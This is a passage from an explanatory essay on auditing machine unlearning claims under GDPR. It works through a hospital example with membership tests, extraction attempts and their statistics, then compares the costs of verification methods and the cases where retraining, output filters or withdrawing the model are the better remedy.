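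Other organisations may also have copies of the model. Under Article 19, an organisation that erases personal data must inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB notes that this may apply when a developer has passed its model to another organisation. If the hospital shared its classifier with three clinics, updating its own copy would leave the clinics' copies unchanged, so the auditor should ask for a list of recipients.

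### An audit with numbers

Suppose the hospital also fine-tuned a language model on past doctors' letters to draft new ones. A clinic withdraws 200 of the past letters. The hospital applies an approximate update and claims that nobody can recognise the withdrawn letters or obtain the phone numbers in them by querying the model. The auditor gets the withdrawn letters and 200 others that the hospital never used, also from that clinic.

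A membership test classifies 208 of the 400 letters correctly, or 52%. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48/400), about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 57%. The auditor runs the same test on the controls:

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 67–75% |
| Updated | 52% | 47–57% |
| Retrained | 51% | 46–56% |

The test detects many letters in the original model, so it works, and it detects far fewer after the update. But this doesn't establish that the updated and retrained models are equally safe. If we treat their results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +8 points. Narrowing the interval for one model to one point either side would take about 9,600 letters, and the clinic withdrew only 200. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, because each row describes a single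 model.

The average could still hide a few exposed letters, like the ten exposed images in the earlier example. To find them, the auditor could have the hospital train 30 more models, each with a random half of the letters in its training data, and then unlearn that half. For each letter, the auditor would use the test to guess whether each model had unlearned it or never trained on it.

The auditor could count a letter as exposed if the test is right at least 25 times out of 30. Guessing would reach 25 for any one letter 0.016% of the time, and for at least one of 200 letters about 3% of the time. A letter that the test identifies 90% of the time would have a 93% chance of being counted as exposed. This calculation requires separately trained models and leaves out the further models needed to set the rule for each letter.

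Next, the auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get the phone number from one letter, and none succeeds. If each attempt worked with probability q, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when q is about 1%, so the test can't rule out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get the number. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

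The calculation covers only the kinds of attempt the auditor made. If all 300 used English, a Hindi prompt might still work every time. Spreading the attempts over many letters also weakens the test for each one. If the model reveals the number from just one of the 200 letters, but does so on every attempt, an auditor who picks a letter at random each time has a 22% chance of never testing that letter.

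The auditor shouldn't accept the hospital's claim that nobody can recognise the letters. The evidence supports only the claim that the update greatly reduced average recognition, as measured by one test, and that 300 attempts of a stated kind failed to recover one phone number. If the clinic needs protection for every patient, the hospital has to run the test for individual letters or retrain.

### What the evidence costs

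Xue and colleagues compare verification methods on seven criteria, including required access, efficiency and whether they can check single records. For an auditor, the most important comparison is between the computation and access a method needs and the conclusion it can justify.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One training run | Retained data, code and trustworthy records | The forget set did not influence the new weights |
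| Influence estimate | Often far below one run; three to five runs per query for MAGIC | Weights and training data | The removal should have roughly this effect |
| Scores after a closed-form edit | A set of queries | Outputs | The tested prompts now give different answers |
| Population membership test | A set of queries | Outputs, forgotten records and similar unseen ones | This test finds little or much leakage on average |
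| Membership test for each record | Often hundreds of training runs | Ability to repeat training and unlearning | These records are still recognisable, or this test found none |
| Audit of ε | 60 to 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning in the 2026 audit | The same, plus initial weights and data order | The method's ε is above a certain limit |
| Certificate | The update, plus any loss of accuracy from noise | Proof, settings and evidence for every assumption | No test can beat the stated limit, if all assumptions hold |
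| Recovery test | From a few queries to thousands of training steps | Outputs or weights | The information remains, or it survived no attack within this budget |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 11 days for a million steps of a tiny network | Commitments to data and models | The stated algorithm produced the committed model |

Several of these methods take more computation than the retraining they are supposed to replace. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers, each on half the data, which together took about as much computation as 128 full training runs. If each of the 10,240 unlearning runs per unlearning method took 5% of the computation used to train its original classifier, this would add the equivalent of 256 full runs. A provider wouldn't need all of this for one request, because the experiment compared methods and covered thousands of images, but the provider would still need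 many models to test each record properly.

An audit needs enough runs to be informative. In one of the tests by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, ten runs were too few to establish any positive lower limit on ε, even if every guess was correct. Their main audit of uncertified methods used 60 rounds per setting, which is out of reach for a large language model. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, so 60 such runs would cost over $6 billion.

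A provider can spread the compute for an audit over many requests. Suppose 60 audit rounds take as much compute as 63 training runs, and each update then takes 5% of a run. After 67 requests, the audit and updates together will have used less compute than retraining for each request. But the hospital could instead collect a month's requests and retrain once for all of them. The audit alone would then use as much compute as more than five years of monthly retraining, and it would still not prove that the method works on unusual future requests. How long the hospital may wait depends on what counts as "undue delay" under Article 17.

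### When another remedy is better

Retraining is the better remedy when a model is small, or when the private data entered only in a short final stage of training. In the letters example, the hospital can return to the public language model and repeat the fine-tuning without the 200 withdrawn letters. That takes one fine-tuning run, while the test for individual letters takes at least 30. An update that takes less compute can be useful as a temporary measure until the next scheduled retraining, as long as the hospital describes it as temporary.

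Retraining doesn't help when the retained data still contains the fact. If a man wants a chatbot to stop giving out his address, and many public documents mention it, an output filter may protect him sooner and better. The provider should call this suppression and test it with rewordings, translations and repeated questions. The EDPB lists output filters among measures that can reduce risk, but notes that measures aimed at outputs may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. A filter is a poor remedy once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

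Withdrawing the model makes more sense when the provider can't identify the forget set, has lost the records needed for retraining, or obtained much of the training data unlawfully. Under the EDPB's Opinion, an authority can order a provider to erase the model itself if erasing part of the dataset isn't possible. The authority has to consider whether this is proportionate, given the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and whether retraining would fix the problem. One patient's forty X-rays would rarely justify shutting down a useful diagnostic tool that the hospital could retrain in a week.

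If recovery tests restore a dangerous capability within a likely attacker's budget, the provider should withdraw the model or delay its release. This works best before anyone else has the weights. After an open release, the provider can stop distributing the model and ask others to delete it, but can't recall copies already downloaded.
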